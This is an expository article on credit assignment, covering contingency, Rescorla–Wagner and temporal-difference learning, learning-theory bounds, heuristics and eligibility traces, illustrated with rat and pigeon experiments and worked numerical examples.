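# Shortcuts in learning what causes what: speed, flexibility and transfer to new situations

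## The problem of finding which action caused an outcome

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions or cues were responsible for an outcome. Psychologists study it in animals that learn to find food or avoid harm. Computer scientists study it in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns from rewards by trial and error. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave the question its usual form in 1961, when he asked how to divide the credit for a successful strategy among the many decisions behind it. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) collect half a dozen later restatements in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and find broad agreement on the informal idea, but much less on how to quantify it.

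A rat in a test chamber grooms, presses a lever and hears a click, and then a food pellet drops into the tray. From this one episode, the rat could link the food to grooming, pressing the lever, the click, or the chamber itself, with its smell and dim light. It could also link the food to a combination, such as grooming and then pressing. A learned link between a cue or action and an outcome is called an association.

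Suppose the lever works the feeder, and the feeder clicks as it turns. The association between pressing and food is relevant because pressing affects whether food comes, while grooming merely happened beforehand. The click is relevant as a cue, since it is a good sign that food is coming and a rat that hears it does well to go to the tray. But producing the click by itself would not bring food, as an experimenter could show by playing a recording of it.

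A learner can easily credit an outcome to an action that didn't cause it. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) describe an experiment in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave pigeons five seconds of access to food every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Nearly every bird still developed some stereotyped act. On Skinner's account, a bird happens to be doing something when the food appears, so it does that thing more often, which makes it more likely to be doing it at the next delivery.

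*Cholinergic modulation enables scalable action selection learning* separates two problems. Temporal credit assignment is working out when the cause occurred, for example whether it was the grooming some seconds ago or the press just now. Structural credit assignment is working out which of several simultaneous candidates was the cause, such as the press, the light or the smell of the chamber. The two problems combine when cues arrive with gaps between them, as they mostly do outside a laboratory.

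People can solve the temporal problem when they know how far back the cause lies. In *Neural mechanisms of credit assignment for delayed outcomes during contingent learning*, Witkowski, Rondot and colleagues had people choose between two abstract shapes, each of which led to one of two gift cards with a probability that drifted over time. The gift card came from the choice just made in one condition and from the choice before that in the other, so that an unrelated decision separated cause and outcome. Participants' later choices followed the correct pairings in both conditions, though somewhat less precisely in the delayed one (the difference only just reached significance). But participants could see on the screen which condition they were in, information that a rat does not get.

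### How much difference an action makes

The standard measure of relevance is contingency, or how much more likely an outcome is with a cue or action than without it:

contingency = P(outcome given action) − P(outcome without action)

Suppose an observer cuts a session into 100 short intervals and notes for each one whether the rat pressed, whether it groomed and whether food came. With invented counts:

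| | Food | No food | Probability of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed | 10 | 10 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| Did not press | 4 | 76 | 4/80 = 0.05 |
| Groomed | 7 | 43 | 7/50 = 0.14 |
| Did not groom | 7 | 43 | 7/50 = 0.14 |

Pressing has a contingency of 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. Grooming has a contingency of zero, even though food accompanied it seven times, only three fewer than pressing. Contingency can also be negative, as it is during parts of the task in *Impaired awareness of action-outcome contingency and causality during healthy ageing*, when acting lowers the chance of a reward.

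Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, used rats to test whether animals are sensitive to contingency or only to the number of pairings. One group heard tones and received shocks at random, so a shock was equally likely with the tone on or off. A second group got the same treatment, except that Rescorla left out every shock that would have fallen outside a tone. Both groups therefore received the same average number of shocks during tones. Later, he played the tone while the rats were pressing a lever for food, to see whether fear would make them stop. The second group's pressing dropped sharply, while the first group pressed almost as much as before.

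His follow-up with 80 rats varied both probabilities. Rats with a 0.1 chance of shock during each two-minute tone, and none at other times, feared the tone considerably more than rats with a 0.4 chance at all times. The first group had received far fewer shocks during the tone, so the number of pairings cannot explain their greater fear.

Contingency can also be a poor guide to causes. Suppose the rat grooms just before every press. It grooms in 40 intervals, the 20 with a press and 20 others, and finds food in 11 of them, against 3 of the remaining 60. Because grooming accompanies every press, it has a contingency of 0.275 − 0.05 = 0.225 even though it has no effect on food. This is a spurious correlation, a regularity in past experience that does not reflect a cause and may vanish. The remedy is to compare intervals with and without grooming while holding pressing constant. Among the intervals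 without a press, food comes in 1 of 20 with grooming and 3 of 60 without, which is the same rate. But this comparison is impossible if the rat never grooms without pressing.

Cutting time into intervals is also somewhat arbitrary, since a rat moving about freely has no natural "trials" in which it did not act. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* avoids this by comparing the rate of reward during a cue with the rate over the whole session.

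### States, actions and values

In reinforcement learning, a state is the situation the agent is in, such as standing at the lever with the light on. An action is what the agent does in that state, and a reward is a number it receives, perhaps 1 for a pellet and 0 for nothing. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Learning means finding a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run, which can require passing up a small reward now.

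Value is the reward a learner expects to follow from a state or action. Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology*, define the value of a state as the expected sum of future rewards under a given policy, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor, γ (gamma). With γ = 0.9, a pellet counts as 1 if it arrives on the next step, 0.9 if it arrives one step later, and 0.81 if it arrives two steps later. Value depends on the policy, so standing at the lever has little value for an agent that never presses it.

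### Learning from surprise

The best-known rule for how associations change comes from Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, who published it in 1972. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, lay it out for Pavlovian conditioning, in which a cue signals an outcome whatever the animal does. Writing V for the strength of an association:

change in V = α × β × (R − sum of V)

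R, which psychologists usually write as λ, is the level of association that the outcome can support, and it is higher for a bigger outcome. The sum includes every cue present on the trial. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the outcome received and the outcome expected. α (alpha) is the cue's salience, or how readily a learner notices it, regardless of how well it predicts the outcome. β (beta) depends on the outcome. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1.

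Let food follow a click three times, with R = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.5, so that α × β = 0.4:

| Trial | V before | Prediction error | Change in V | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.144 | 0.784 |

Each trial changes V less than the one before, because the food is less surprising. If the food then doesn't come, R is 0, the error is −0.784, and V drops to about 0.47.

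Most of the rule's power comes from calculating the error from the summed predictions of all the cues present. Suppose that on trial 4 food does come, and a light as salient as the click accompanies the click for the first time. The click already predicts 0.784 of the food, which leaves an error of 0.216, so the light gains only about 0.086, compared with the 0.4 it would have gained alone on a first trial. Psychologists call this blocking. Leon Kamin had demonstrated it in rats, which learned very little about a second cue when it was added to one they already knew signalled shock. Earlier theories, in which each cue had its own error, could not explain this.

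The same competition between cues explains Rescorla's results with shocks. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, point out that the rule treats the chamber as another cue. When shocks also come without the tone, the chamber alone comes to predict them, so the rat learns little about the tone. A rat can therefore behave as if it had compared the probabilities of shock with and without the tone, even if it calculated neither.

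What the rule lacks is time. It updates once per trial and has no way to represent a press that comes two seconds before the food. Temporal-difference learning, which Subramanian and colleagues trace back to Rescorla and Wagner, fills the gap with an error at every step:

prediction error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, and V(now) and V(next) are the values of the current state and the one that follows. Suppose standing at the lever has a value of 0.3 and the moment just after the click has a value of 0.8. When the rat presses the lever and hears the click, no food has come yet, so r = 0 and the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.42. The learner raises the value of standing at the lever by a fraction of that error. Then the food arrives and the episode ends, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.2, which raises the value of the moment after the click. Over repeated episodes,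 credit spreads back from the food to the events that led to it. Many learners speed this up with an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent events that sets how much credit each receives.

A prediction error can result from luck rather than from the agent's action. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) illustrates this with a small game in which the agent's first action picks one of two branches. On one branch, its last action determines whether it gets a reward of 1 or 0. On the other, a coin toss determines the reward and the last action has no effect. An agent that wins the toss expected 0.5 and got 1, so its prediction error is +0.5. If it credits its last action with that error, it wrongly learns that the action helped. The errors from wins and losses cancel out only over many plays.

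Li and colleagues instead want to assign credit by causal effect, so that an action gets credit only if a different action would have changed the result. The exact calculation covers every subset of the actions that the agent might have taken differently. For 20 actions that is 1,048,576 subsets, so in practice they estimate the answer from samples.

Animals rely on shortcuts, which are rules or biases that narrow the associations a learner considers or favours, because they do not check every possible cause of an outcome. One shortcut is to credit the most recent action. Another is to expect certain kinds of cause for certain kinds of outcome. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, this would mean giving some cues a higher α for a given outcome before any evidence is available. Learners can also pay less attention to cues that were useless before. Blocking is arguably another shortcut, since the established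 cue keeps the credit and the learner never finds out whether the new cue would have predicted the outcome equally well.

### Measuring speed and flexibility

Researchers usually measure learning speed by the number of trials a learner needs to reach a criterion, such as nine correct choices out of ten. For artificial agents, they count episodes or single steps instead.

Trial counts are a poor way to compare how fast animals learn, though, unless the time between trials is the same. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a brief tone. Mice with one minute between trials took 94 trials on average to show that they had learned, while mice with ten minutes between trials took 8.8. Both groups needed about the same total training time.

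Standard temporal-difference models do not predict this result, because the amount learned per trial is a free parameter in them. Burke and colleagues explain it with a model in which each reward triggers learning about the cues that came before it. Researchers still dispute whether animals learn backwards from reward to cue, as in this model, or forwards from cue to reward. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends the backward view against a recent experiment on free rewards that seemed to favour the forward one.

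Flexibility is how quickly and correctly behaviour adjusts when the links between actions and outcomes change. One test is a reversal, in which experimenters swap the links. In *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior*, rats had two levers that produced different foods, and then each lever began to produce the other's food. Another test changes the value of an outcome by letting the rat eat its fill of one food before it chooses between the levers. A rat that has learned the swap and no longer wants that food should avoid the lever that now produces it.

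Experimenters can also remove the contingency while still pairing the action with the outcome. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, the first press in any one-second period had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet, and each second without a press had the same chance of bringing a free pellet. The contingency between pressing and that kind of pellet was 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, although presses still produced pellets as often as before. Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, had earlier set both probabilities second by second for 57 rats pressing for water. This method keeps the contingency fixed however fast a rat presses.

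Pearce and Bouton describe a different kind of test, which uses new combinations of cues. Animals first see red or blue lines, either horizontal or vertical, and find food with red regardless of orientation. They then see new colours and orientations. For some animals colour still signals food, and for others orientation now does. Comparing the two groups shows whether the animals learned only about red or also learned to attend to colour.

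These tests differ in how far they depart from the learner's training. A situation is in distribution when it comes from the same mix as the training, like another day in the same chamber with the pellets arriving at slightly different moments. It is out of distribution when it differs systematically from the training, as when the experimenter disconnects the lever or silences the feeder. The distinction matters because different associations can produce the same behaviour. As long as every press makes a click, a rat that runs to the tray because it heard the click looks the same as one that runs there because it pressed the lever. When the feeder is silent, only the rat that relies on its own press still gets to the tray on time.

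## Why considering fewer possibilities speeds up learning

A learner that considers fewer explanations needs less evidence to choose between them. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data learning takes, puts a figure on the saving. Suppose a rat's chamber has 20 cues, such as a light, a tone and a smell, and each is either present or absent on a given trial. A rule predicts from these cues whether food will come. The learner starts with a set of candidate rules, H, and picks any rule that fits every trial so far. If the true rule is in the set, this many trials are enough:

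m = (1/ε) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here |H| is the number of rules in the set and ln is the natural logarithm. The learner can tolerate an error rate of ε (epsilon), and δ (delta) is the risk that an unlucky run of trials leaves it with a rule that errs more often. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner has at least a 95% chance of finding a rule that is right at least 90% of the time.

Mohri gives a short proof in *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets*. A rule counts as bad if it is wrong more than 10% of the time. A bad rule has less than a 0.9 chance of fitting one trial, so its chance of fitting 67 independent trials is less than 0.9^67, or about 0.0009. If the set holds 40 rules, the chance that any bad rule fits all 67 trials is at most 40 times that, or about 3%. The number of trials needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, because each extra trial cuts a bad rule's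 chance of fitting every trial by at least a tenth.

| Rules the learner considers | Number of rules | Trials that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| One cue, or its absence, decides | 40 | 67 |
| Any conjunction of cues | 3^20 (about 3.5 billion) | 250 |
| Any rule at all | 2^1,048,576 | 7.3 million |

A conjunction is a rule like "food comes when the light is on and the tone is off". Each cue can be required, forbidden or irrelevant, so 20 cues give 3^20 rules. The learner can start by treating the state of every cue on the first trial with food as a requirement, then drop each requirement that a later trial with food violates. This way, it doesn't have to check the rules one by one.

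The last row covers every way of assigning food or no food to the 1,048,576 possible combinations of cues. Mohri notes that the bound is loose for large sets, but this learner would need a great many trials even by a tighter calculation. If all combinations are equally common, and the learner remembers those it has met and guesses on the rest, it would need about 1.7 million trials to bring its average error down to 10%. At one trial a minute without a break, that would take more than three years.

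Computer scientists call a learner's preference for some rules over others its inductive bias. In *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, Haussler (1986) measured the bias created by restricting which rules a learner considers, including restricting them to conjunctions, in a way that relates directly to learning performance.

The bound assumes that later trials come from the same mix as the training trials and that one rule fits perfectly. If food depends partly on chance, the learner has to compare the rules' error rates instead. Mohri's bound for that case is (ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/(2ε²) trials. For the 40 single-cue rules, that is 369 trials, after which each rule's observed error rate is probably within 0.1 of its true one.

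### The price of leaving out the right rule

Now suppose food comes when exactly one of the light and the tone is on, and each cue is on half the time, independently of the others. When the light is on, food comes only if the tone is off, and when the light is off, food comes only if the tone is on. Either way, food comes half the time, so the contingency between the light and food is zero. The same is true of the tone. All 40 single-cue rules are right half the time, and more trials will not improve them.

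The Rescorla–Wagner rule adds up a separate strength for each cue, so it also cannot represent this pattern unless the animal treats the light and tone together as an extra cue.

Considering more rules doesn't necessarily help. The best of the 3.5 billion conjunctions, such as "light on and tone off", misses half the food and is right 75% of the time. A learner that considers every rule involving at most two cues has only 1,942 candidates, but they include the right one, and 106 trials are enough.

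### Bias and variance

Statisticians describe the same trade in terms of bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the truth and the learner's average prediction, where the average runs over all the samples of trials it might have had. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. For squared error:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Noise is the luck in the outcomes, which no learner can predict.

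Suppose the light and tone are the only cues, and two learners each see ten trials of all four combinations. One learner estimates a separate chance of food for each combination. The other ignores the tone and makes only two estimates, one with the light on and one with it off. The table leaves out noise, which is the same for both.

| What food depends on | Error if the learner ignores the tone | Error if it uses both cues |
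|---|---|---|
| Light: 80% chance when on, 20% when off | 0 + 0.008 = 0.008 | 0 + 0.016 = 0.016 |
| Difference: 80% chance when exactly one cue is on, 20% otherwise | 0.09 + 0.008 = 0.098 | 0 + 0.016 = 0.016 |

In each sum, the first number is bias² and the second is variance. Ignoring the tone gives the learner 20 trials for each estimate instead of 10, which halves the variance. But if food depends on whether the cues differ, that learner's average estimate is 50% in every situation, which is off by 0.3, so the bias² is 0.3² = 0.09. More trials would shrink the variance but not the bias.

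Ignoring a relevant cue can even improve predictions. Suppose that when the light is on, the chance of food is 85% with the tone and 75% without it, and when the light is off, it is 25% with the tone and 15% without it. With 10 trials of each combination, ignoring the tone adds 0.05² = 0.0025 in squared bias but reduces variance by about 0.008. With 100 trials of each, the reduction is only about 0.0008, and the learner that uses both cues predicts better.

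### No free lunch

A learner that favours some rules is betting that the truth is among them. In 1996 the mathematician David Wolpert proved that a learner must make such a bet to do better than chance on average. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) explains that every learner gets exactly 50% of unseen cases right on average across all possible yes/no problems.

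For any combination of the 20 cues that the rat has not met, exactly half of all the rules that fit its experience so far predict food, and the other half predict no food. If every rule is equally likely to be true, the rat cannot use its experience to predict whether the new combination will bring food.

The theorem doesn't make all learners equally good in practice, because its average gives every rule the same weight, and almost all of them are patternless lists of a million answers. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that the theorem assumes a world with no structure for a learner to exploit.

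Wolpert returned to the theorem in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), showing that a learner's performance depends on how well its preferences match the probability of each rule being true. A shortcut therefore helps if it favours the kinds of rules that actually occur. Wolpert applies the same reasoning to cross-validation, the practice of testing a method on data held back from its training. A general preference for methods that pass this test also rests on an assumption about what the world is like.

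Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that assuming the truth has a short description is good enough for every interesting problem. "Food comes when the light and tone differ" is short, so a learner with this bias would keep it as a possibility, while a learner limited to single cues would not. But the assumption can only be justified up to a point. The usual reason for expecting the world to stay orderly is that it has been orderly so far, and Lattimore and Hutter point out that this is circular. Animals may inherit some of their assumptions about causes through evolution.

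### When a simple rule predicts better

Psychologists often use "heuristic" to mean a shortcut that ignores part of the available information. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that heuristics can be more accurate than methods that use all the information, even when gathering and processing it takes no effort. They call this a less-is-more effect. It contrasts with the traditional view that heuristics give up some accuracy to save effort.

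The main example is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things scores higher, such as which of two cities has more people. The learner ranks yes/no cues by how often each gives the right answer when the two cities differ on it. The learner then goes down the list and decides by the first cue on which the cities differ, ignoring the rest. If the top cue is having a team in the major soccer league, and only one city has one, the learner picks that city.

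On average across 20 data sets, take-the-best predicted new cases better than multiple regression, which estimates a weight for every cue. It looked up an average of 2.4 cues per judgement, compared with 7.7 for regression. Tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option and weights them equally, also predicted new cases better than regression. Regression was better only at fitting the cases used to estimate its weights.

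How well take-the-best compares with more powerful methods depends on how researchers test them. In 2003 Chater and colleagues compared it with a neural network and other flexible methods on the city problem. Take-the-best matched or beat them when trained on up to 40% of the cities, but did worse when trained on more. However, the test included the training cases, which favours methods that memorise. When Brighton tested the methods only on new cases, take-the-best beat the others at every sample size.

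Gigerenzer and Brighton attribute the advantage to lower variance. Take-the-best ignores how far the cues overlap, so it doesn't have to estimate the overlap from a few cases. They compared it with a version that does estimate the overlap, in two artificial environments. Take-the-best did better when the cues overlapped and were strongly related to the outcome. It did worse when the cues were unrelated to each other, even though it had no bias in that environment.

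Some evidence suggests that people benefit too. In *Decision heuristics in contexts integrating action selection and execution* (Dundon, Colas and colleagues, 2023), 53 people chose one of two cursors and steered it to a dock, 360 times each. They could use a simple rule, choosing the cursor whose direction of travel came closest in angle to the goal, or take the more thorough approach of planning the route. The researchers inferred each person's strategy from which choices were hard for them, and classed 14 people as using the rule and 19 as planning. The rule users chose and steered better than the planners. But people picked their own strategies, so the more skilful ones may have preferred the rule.

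Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, offer a different explanation of less-is-more effects. A prior is what a learner assumes before it sees any data, and the stronger the prior, the more data it takes to overturn it. Their first model starts from a form of regression that chooses the cue weights to minimise

squared error on known cases + θ × (sum of squared weights)

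When θ (theta) is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ pulls the weights towards zero, which is equivalent to a stronger prior that they are small. The model also assumes that the learner knows in advance whether each cue's weight is positive or negative. As θ grows without limit, the weights all shrink, but their relative sizes become equal. Only relative size matters when the learner compares two options, so the model becomes tallying. A second model, whose prior suppresses information about the overlap between cues, becomes take-the-best in the same way.

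Both heuristics are therefore at one end of a scale, with ordinary regression at the other. When Parpart and colleagues tried settings along this scale on the same 20 data sets, an intermediate setting always did best, whatever the size of the training sample. They conclude that giving information less weight is better than ignoring it.

One weakness of this comparison is that it finds the best setting by looking at how well each one predicts, but a learner needs a good setting before it makes predictions. It could inherit one or learn one over many related problems. Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, take the second approach to explain how people discover heuristics.

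Gigerenzer and Brighton are right that a heuristic can beat a flexible method that has no useful prior, especially with few cases per cue, overlapping cues and an outcome that is hard to predict. Parpart and colleagues reproduced this with house prices, where take-the-best beat ordinary regression after 20 training comparisons but fell behind after 100. They are also right that a learner can do better still by keeping all the information, if it has a suitable prior and enough computing power. If the prior has finite strength, the learner can also correct itself as data accumulate, unlike tallying with fixed cue directions, which ignores the data.

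With the 20 cues, a learner can give some rules less weight, instead of excluding them, and still learn the favoured rules almost as quickly. Suppose it gives half its prior weight to the 40 single-cue rules, shared equally, and half to the other 1,902 rules involving at most two cues. It always picks a rule with the highest weight among those that still fit. In the bound, ln(1/weight) then replaces ln|H|. Each single-cue rule has a weight of 1/80, so the learner needs 74 trials to learn one, instead of the 67 it would need if the other rules were excluded. If food turns out to depend on whether the light and tone differ, 113 trials are enough, while a learner with only the 40 rules would never learn this. Excluding the 1,902 rules still saves the learner from keeping track of them, which may matter more for a rat than saving seven trials.

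### Guesses that shorten the planning horizon

In all these examples, the learner finds out the outcome straight away. If a reward comes many steps after the action, the learner has to look further ahead. With a discount factor of γ, it looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, a distance called the horizon. For γ = 0.99, the horizon is about 100 steps. According to *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021), the experience a learner needs grows at least as fast as the square of the horizon.

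They shorten the horizon with a heuristic, which in their work means a guess at the best value the agent can achieve from each state. Writing h for this guess, they train the agent on an altered problem:

new reward = r + (1 − λ) × γ × average h(next state)

new discount factor = λ × γ

λ (lambda) runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the agent faces the original problem. At 0, it looks one step ahead and relies on the guess for everything later. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5, the new discount factor is 0.495, so the horizon drops from 100 steps to about two. A rat that moves to the lever, a state with a guessed value of 0.6, would get 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.3, as soon as it arrived.

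The loss in performance again splits into two parts. Let V* be the best possible value in the original problem and V the value of the agent's policy, and let W* and W be the same quantities in the altered problem. Then:

V*(start) − V(start) = regret + bias

regret = λ[W*(start) − W(start)] + (1 − λ)/(1 − γ) × [W*(visited) − W(visited)]

bias = [V*(start) − W*(start)] + γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ) × average of [h(next) − W*(next)]

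"Visited" means an average over the states the policy visits, and "next" refers to the states that follow them. Regret is the loss from not yet having solved the altered problem, and it is easier to reduce when the horizon is short. Bias is the loss from solving the altered problem instead of the original one, and it is zero if the guess is perfect or λ is 1. If the guess is off by at most e in every state, the bias is at most e × (1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)², which is about 30e when γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5.

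Adding the same amount to every guess changes neither part, so only the differences between states' guesses matter. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with ten states in a row. There is a small reward just to the left of the start, but the best policy is to go right, through a penalty. An agent that only halves its discount factor becomes short-sighted and doesn't find the best policy. Using the values of that short-sighted policy as the guess, with λ = 0.5, doesn't lead to the best policy either. Using the values of a policy that moves at random does lead to it, because those values rise and fall along the row in the same way as the true ones. This works even though moving at random earns less from the start than the short-sighted policy does.

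Guesses that are too high are a particular problem because they draw the agent towards states that are worse than they look. Cheng and colleagues therefore prefer what they call improvable heuristics, whose guess for each state is no higher than what the agent would expect from its best next step plus the discounted guess for the state after it. With such a heuristic, h never exceeds W*, so the second part of the bias cannot add to the loss.

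They raise λ towards 1 during training, so the guess matters less and less. On a simulated robot arm that got no credit until it reached its target, a standard algorithm had trouble learning. With a guess based on the distance to the target, it reached the best performance much faster. Results on four movement tasks were more mixed, with only a minor gain on one and possibly a worse final policy on another. The team also tuned the schedule for λ separately for each task and heuristic, which may have made the method look somewhat better than it is.

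Later work extends the method and tests what happens when the guess is poor. *Improving Offline RL by Blending Heuristics* (Geng, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to agents that learn only from a fixed record. This version uses the rewards that followed each state in the record as the guess, and relies on it more in the stretches that went well. It improved four existing algorithms by an average of 9% over 27 data sets. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) separates bias from variance for agents that plan over a short horizon without seeing the full state.

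*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) applies the split between regret and bias to rewards from vision-language models, which judge from images whether an agent is making progress. Crediting the agent with progress it hasn't made (a false positive) increases the bias and can slow learning, while missing real progress doesn't change the upper bound on the bias.

*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) studies rewards that people design as hints. A standard algorithm often failed with rewards that non-experts wrote for simulated robots. When training also required improvement on the real task, agents trained on the non-experts' rewards could perform as well as those trained on experts' rewards.

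## Crediting whatever happened just before

A learner that knows nothing about how its surroundings work can still guess that causes come shortly before their effects. Computer scientists call this the recency heuristic. *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning* (Daley, Machado and White, 2024) takes its definition from Richard Sutton, who wrote in 1984 that a learner using the heuristic credits past actions according to how recently it took them. The guess works well for a rat whose lever drops a pellet at once, but badly if the pellet is delayed, because the rat will have done something else in the meantime.

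### How a fading trace shares out credit

The standard version is TD(λ), which Sutton published in 1988. It extends temporal-difference learning with an eligibility trace. The learner keeps two numbers for every state, a value and a trace, and does four things at each step:

1. It multiplies every trace by γλ.
2. It adds 1 to the trace of the current state.
3. It calculates the prediction error, r + γV(next) − V(now).
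4. It changes every state's value by α × prediction error × trace.

Here α is the step size, the fraction of the error that the learner corrects. λ runs from 0 to 1 and sets how slowly credit fades (it is unrelated to the λ that blended guesses into rewards). At λ = 0, the learner uses the error to update only the current state. To credit actions as well, the learner keeps separate numbers for each action in each state.

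With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, every trace shrinks to 0.891 of its size at each step. Suppose a rat presses a lever that delivers food ten steps later, and happens to groom one step before the food arrives. When the food arrives, the trace for pressing is 0.891^10, or about 0.32, and the trace for grooming is 0.89. If all values start at zero, the food produces an error of 1. With α = 0.1, pressing gains 0.032 and grooming gains 0.089, so grooming gets nearly three times as much credit as the lever press that produced the food.

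Repeating the same sequence doesn't fix this. The rat needs episodes in which it presses without grooming, or grooms without pressing. Suppose it presses in half of the episodes and, independently, grooms at the crucial moment in half. Suppose also that a lamp stays lit after a press, so the state shows whether the rat pressed.

| Action | Gain from the first episode | Value in the long run |
|---|---|---|
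| Pressing | 0.032 | 0.90 |
| Not pressing | none | 0 |
| Grooming, lamp lit | 0.089 | 0.99 |
| Sitting still, lamp lit | none | 0.99 |

Grooming has a higher long-run value than pressing only because it is closer to the food, so γ discounts the food less. The rat chooses by comparing the actions available at that moment. Pressing is worth 0.90 more than not pressing, while grooming and sitting still are worth the same. The long-run values don't depend on λ, so varied experience separates the cause (pressing) from the bystander (grooming), and the trace affects only how quickly the rat learns the difference.

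The trace matters more if there is no lamp. The rat might be able to tell how long it has been waiting, but nothing around it shows whether it pressed, so the value of waiting is an average over the cases where it pressed and where it didn't. The value of pressing settles at about 0.61 and that of not pressing at 0.29. The difference of 0.32 is exactly what is left of the trace after ten steps. With λ = 0 there would be no difference, however many episodes the rat went through. Grooming and sitting still again end up with equal values.

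### Why the latest event has to count

The fading trace looks like a rough approximation that a better-informed learner could replace. If food always comes ten steps after the press, such a learner could give the most credit to whatever happened ten steps ago. Harry Klopf proposed something like this in 1972, with a curve of credit that rises and then falls as the delay grows. Later researchers simplified his curve to the trace that starts high and fades.

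Daley and colleagues show that the simplification has a mathematical advantage. They describe a learning rule by the weight it gives to each later prediction error when it updates a state. In TD(λ), apart from the usual discounting, the weights are 1, λ, λ² and so on. Another common rule gives full weight to the first few errors and none to the rest. Both satisfy what they call the weak recency heuristic, which requires weights that never rise with delay or become negative. Any rule that satisfies it, with the first weight set to 1, converges to the correct values under the usual conditions, such as a step size that shrinks at a suitable rate. It converges because each full round of updates is expected to shrink the largest error in the table to at most γ times its size.

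They then break the assumption in about the mildest way possible. Their rule ignores the error at the current step and learns from the error one step later:

change in V(now) = α × γ × (prediction error at the next step)

They apply it to a chain of two states with no rewards, so the correct value of both is zero. The agent stays where it is with probability 0.4 and switches with probability 0.6, and γ is 0.9. Let state A start with a value of 1 and state B with −1. The average prediction error in B is

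0.9 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1)) − (−1) = 1.18

and in A it is −1.18. A is too high and should come down. But the agent usually goes from A to B, so the delayed rule usually credits A with B's positive error. On average A changes by 0.9 × (0.6 × 1.18 − 0.4 × 1.18), or about 0.21. With a step size of 1, A rises to 1.21 and B falls to −1.21, and the gap grows by another 21% in each round. The ordinary rule would use A's own error and bring it from 1 to −0.18 in a single round.

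A state's own prediction error contains the term −V(now), which pulls an inflated value back down. The delayed rule drops that term, so it can leave an inflated value uncorrected. The same risk exists for any learner that updates its estimates from its other estimates, including those that store values in neural networks. In this kind of learning, the recency assumption is convenient and also guarantees that the estimates settle.

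Meeting the assumption guarantees convergence, but rules that break it slightly can still converge. The guarantee is about whether the learner eventually gets the values right, and it doesn't make the latest action any more likely to be the cause.

The credit doesn't have to fade smoothly, either. Daley and colleagues compared traces on a row of 19 states, where an agent wandered at random until it reached a reward of 1 at one end or −1 at the other. Some traces faded smoothly and others dropped in steps, with λ adjusted so that all had the same guaranteed rate of convergence. The stepped traces did as well as smooth fading at low learning rates and better at high ones. Traces cut off after 10 or 20 time steps did worse at high learning rates. A long tail, which carries some credit far back, seems to help.

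### Traces for a known delay

In some parts of the brain, learning seems to work best when the signal to learn comes after a particular delay, a pattern that an ordinary trace can't produce. Raharison Ralambomihanta, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces*, cite experiments in which connections between neurons changed most when the signal followed the neurons' activity by about 120 milliseconds in the cerebellum and about two seconds in the striatum.

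Their alternative passes the record of an event through a series of stages, like a chain of chemical reactions. Each stage fills from the one before and drains at the same rate. With n stages and a drain rate of a, the credit for an event t seconds ago is proportional to

t^(n−1) × e^(−at)

which peaks at t = (n − 1)/a. Setting a to (n − 1)/T puts the peak at the known delay, T, and adding stages makes it narrower. For a delay of ten seconds, a six-stage trace gives an event from two seconds ago about 2% of the credit it gives an event from ten seconds ago. An ordinary trace that fades at a rate of 1/T gives the recent event more than twice as much as the older one.

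Raharison Ralambomihanta and colleagues tried this on neural networks that saw a new image every 200 milliseconds but received the error for each image late. On handwritten digits, the ordinary trace worked with a delay of two seconds, or ten images, but failed at four seconds. Traces with more stages kept accuracy high up to ten seconds. On colour photographs, the ordinary trace did worse at every delay they tested.

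The benefit was smaller for agents playing a simplified version of the video game Space Invaders. Even at the shortest delay, the best cascading trace earned at most half as much as a perfect memory. Neighbouring moments in a game are closely related, and the team suspects that blurring them together does more harm than blurring together unrelated images.

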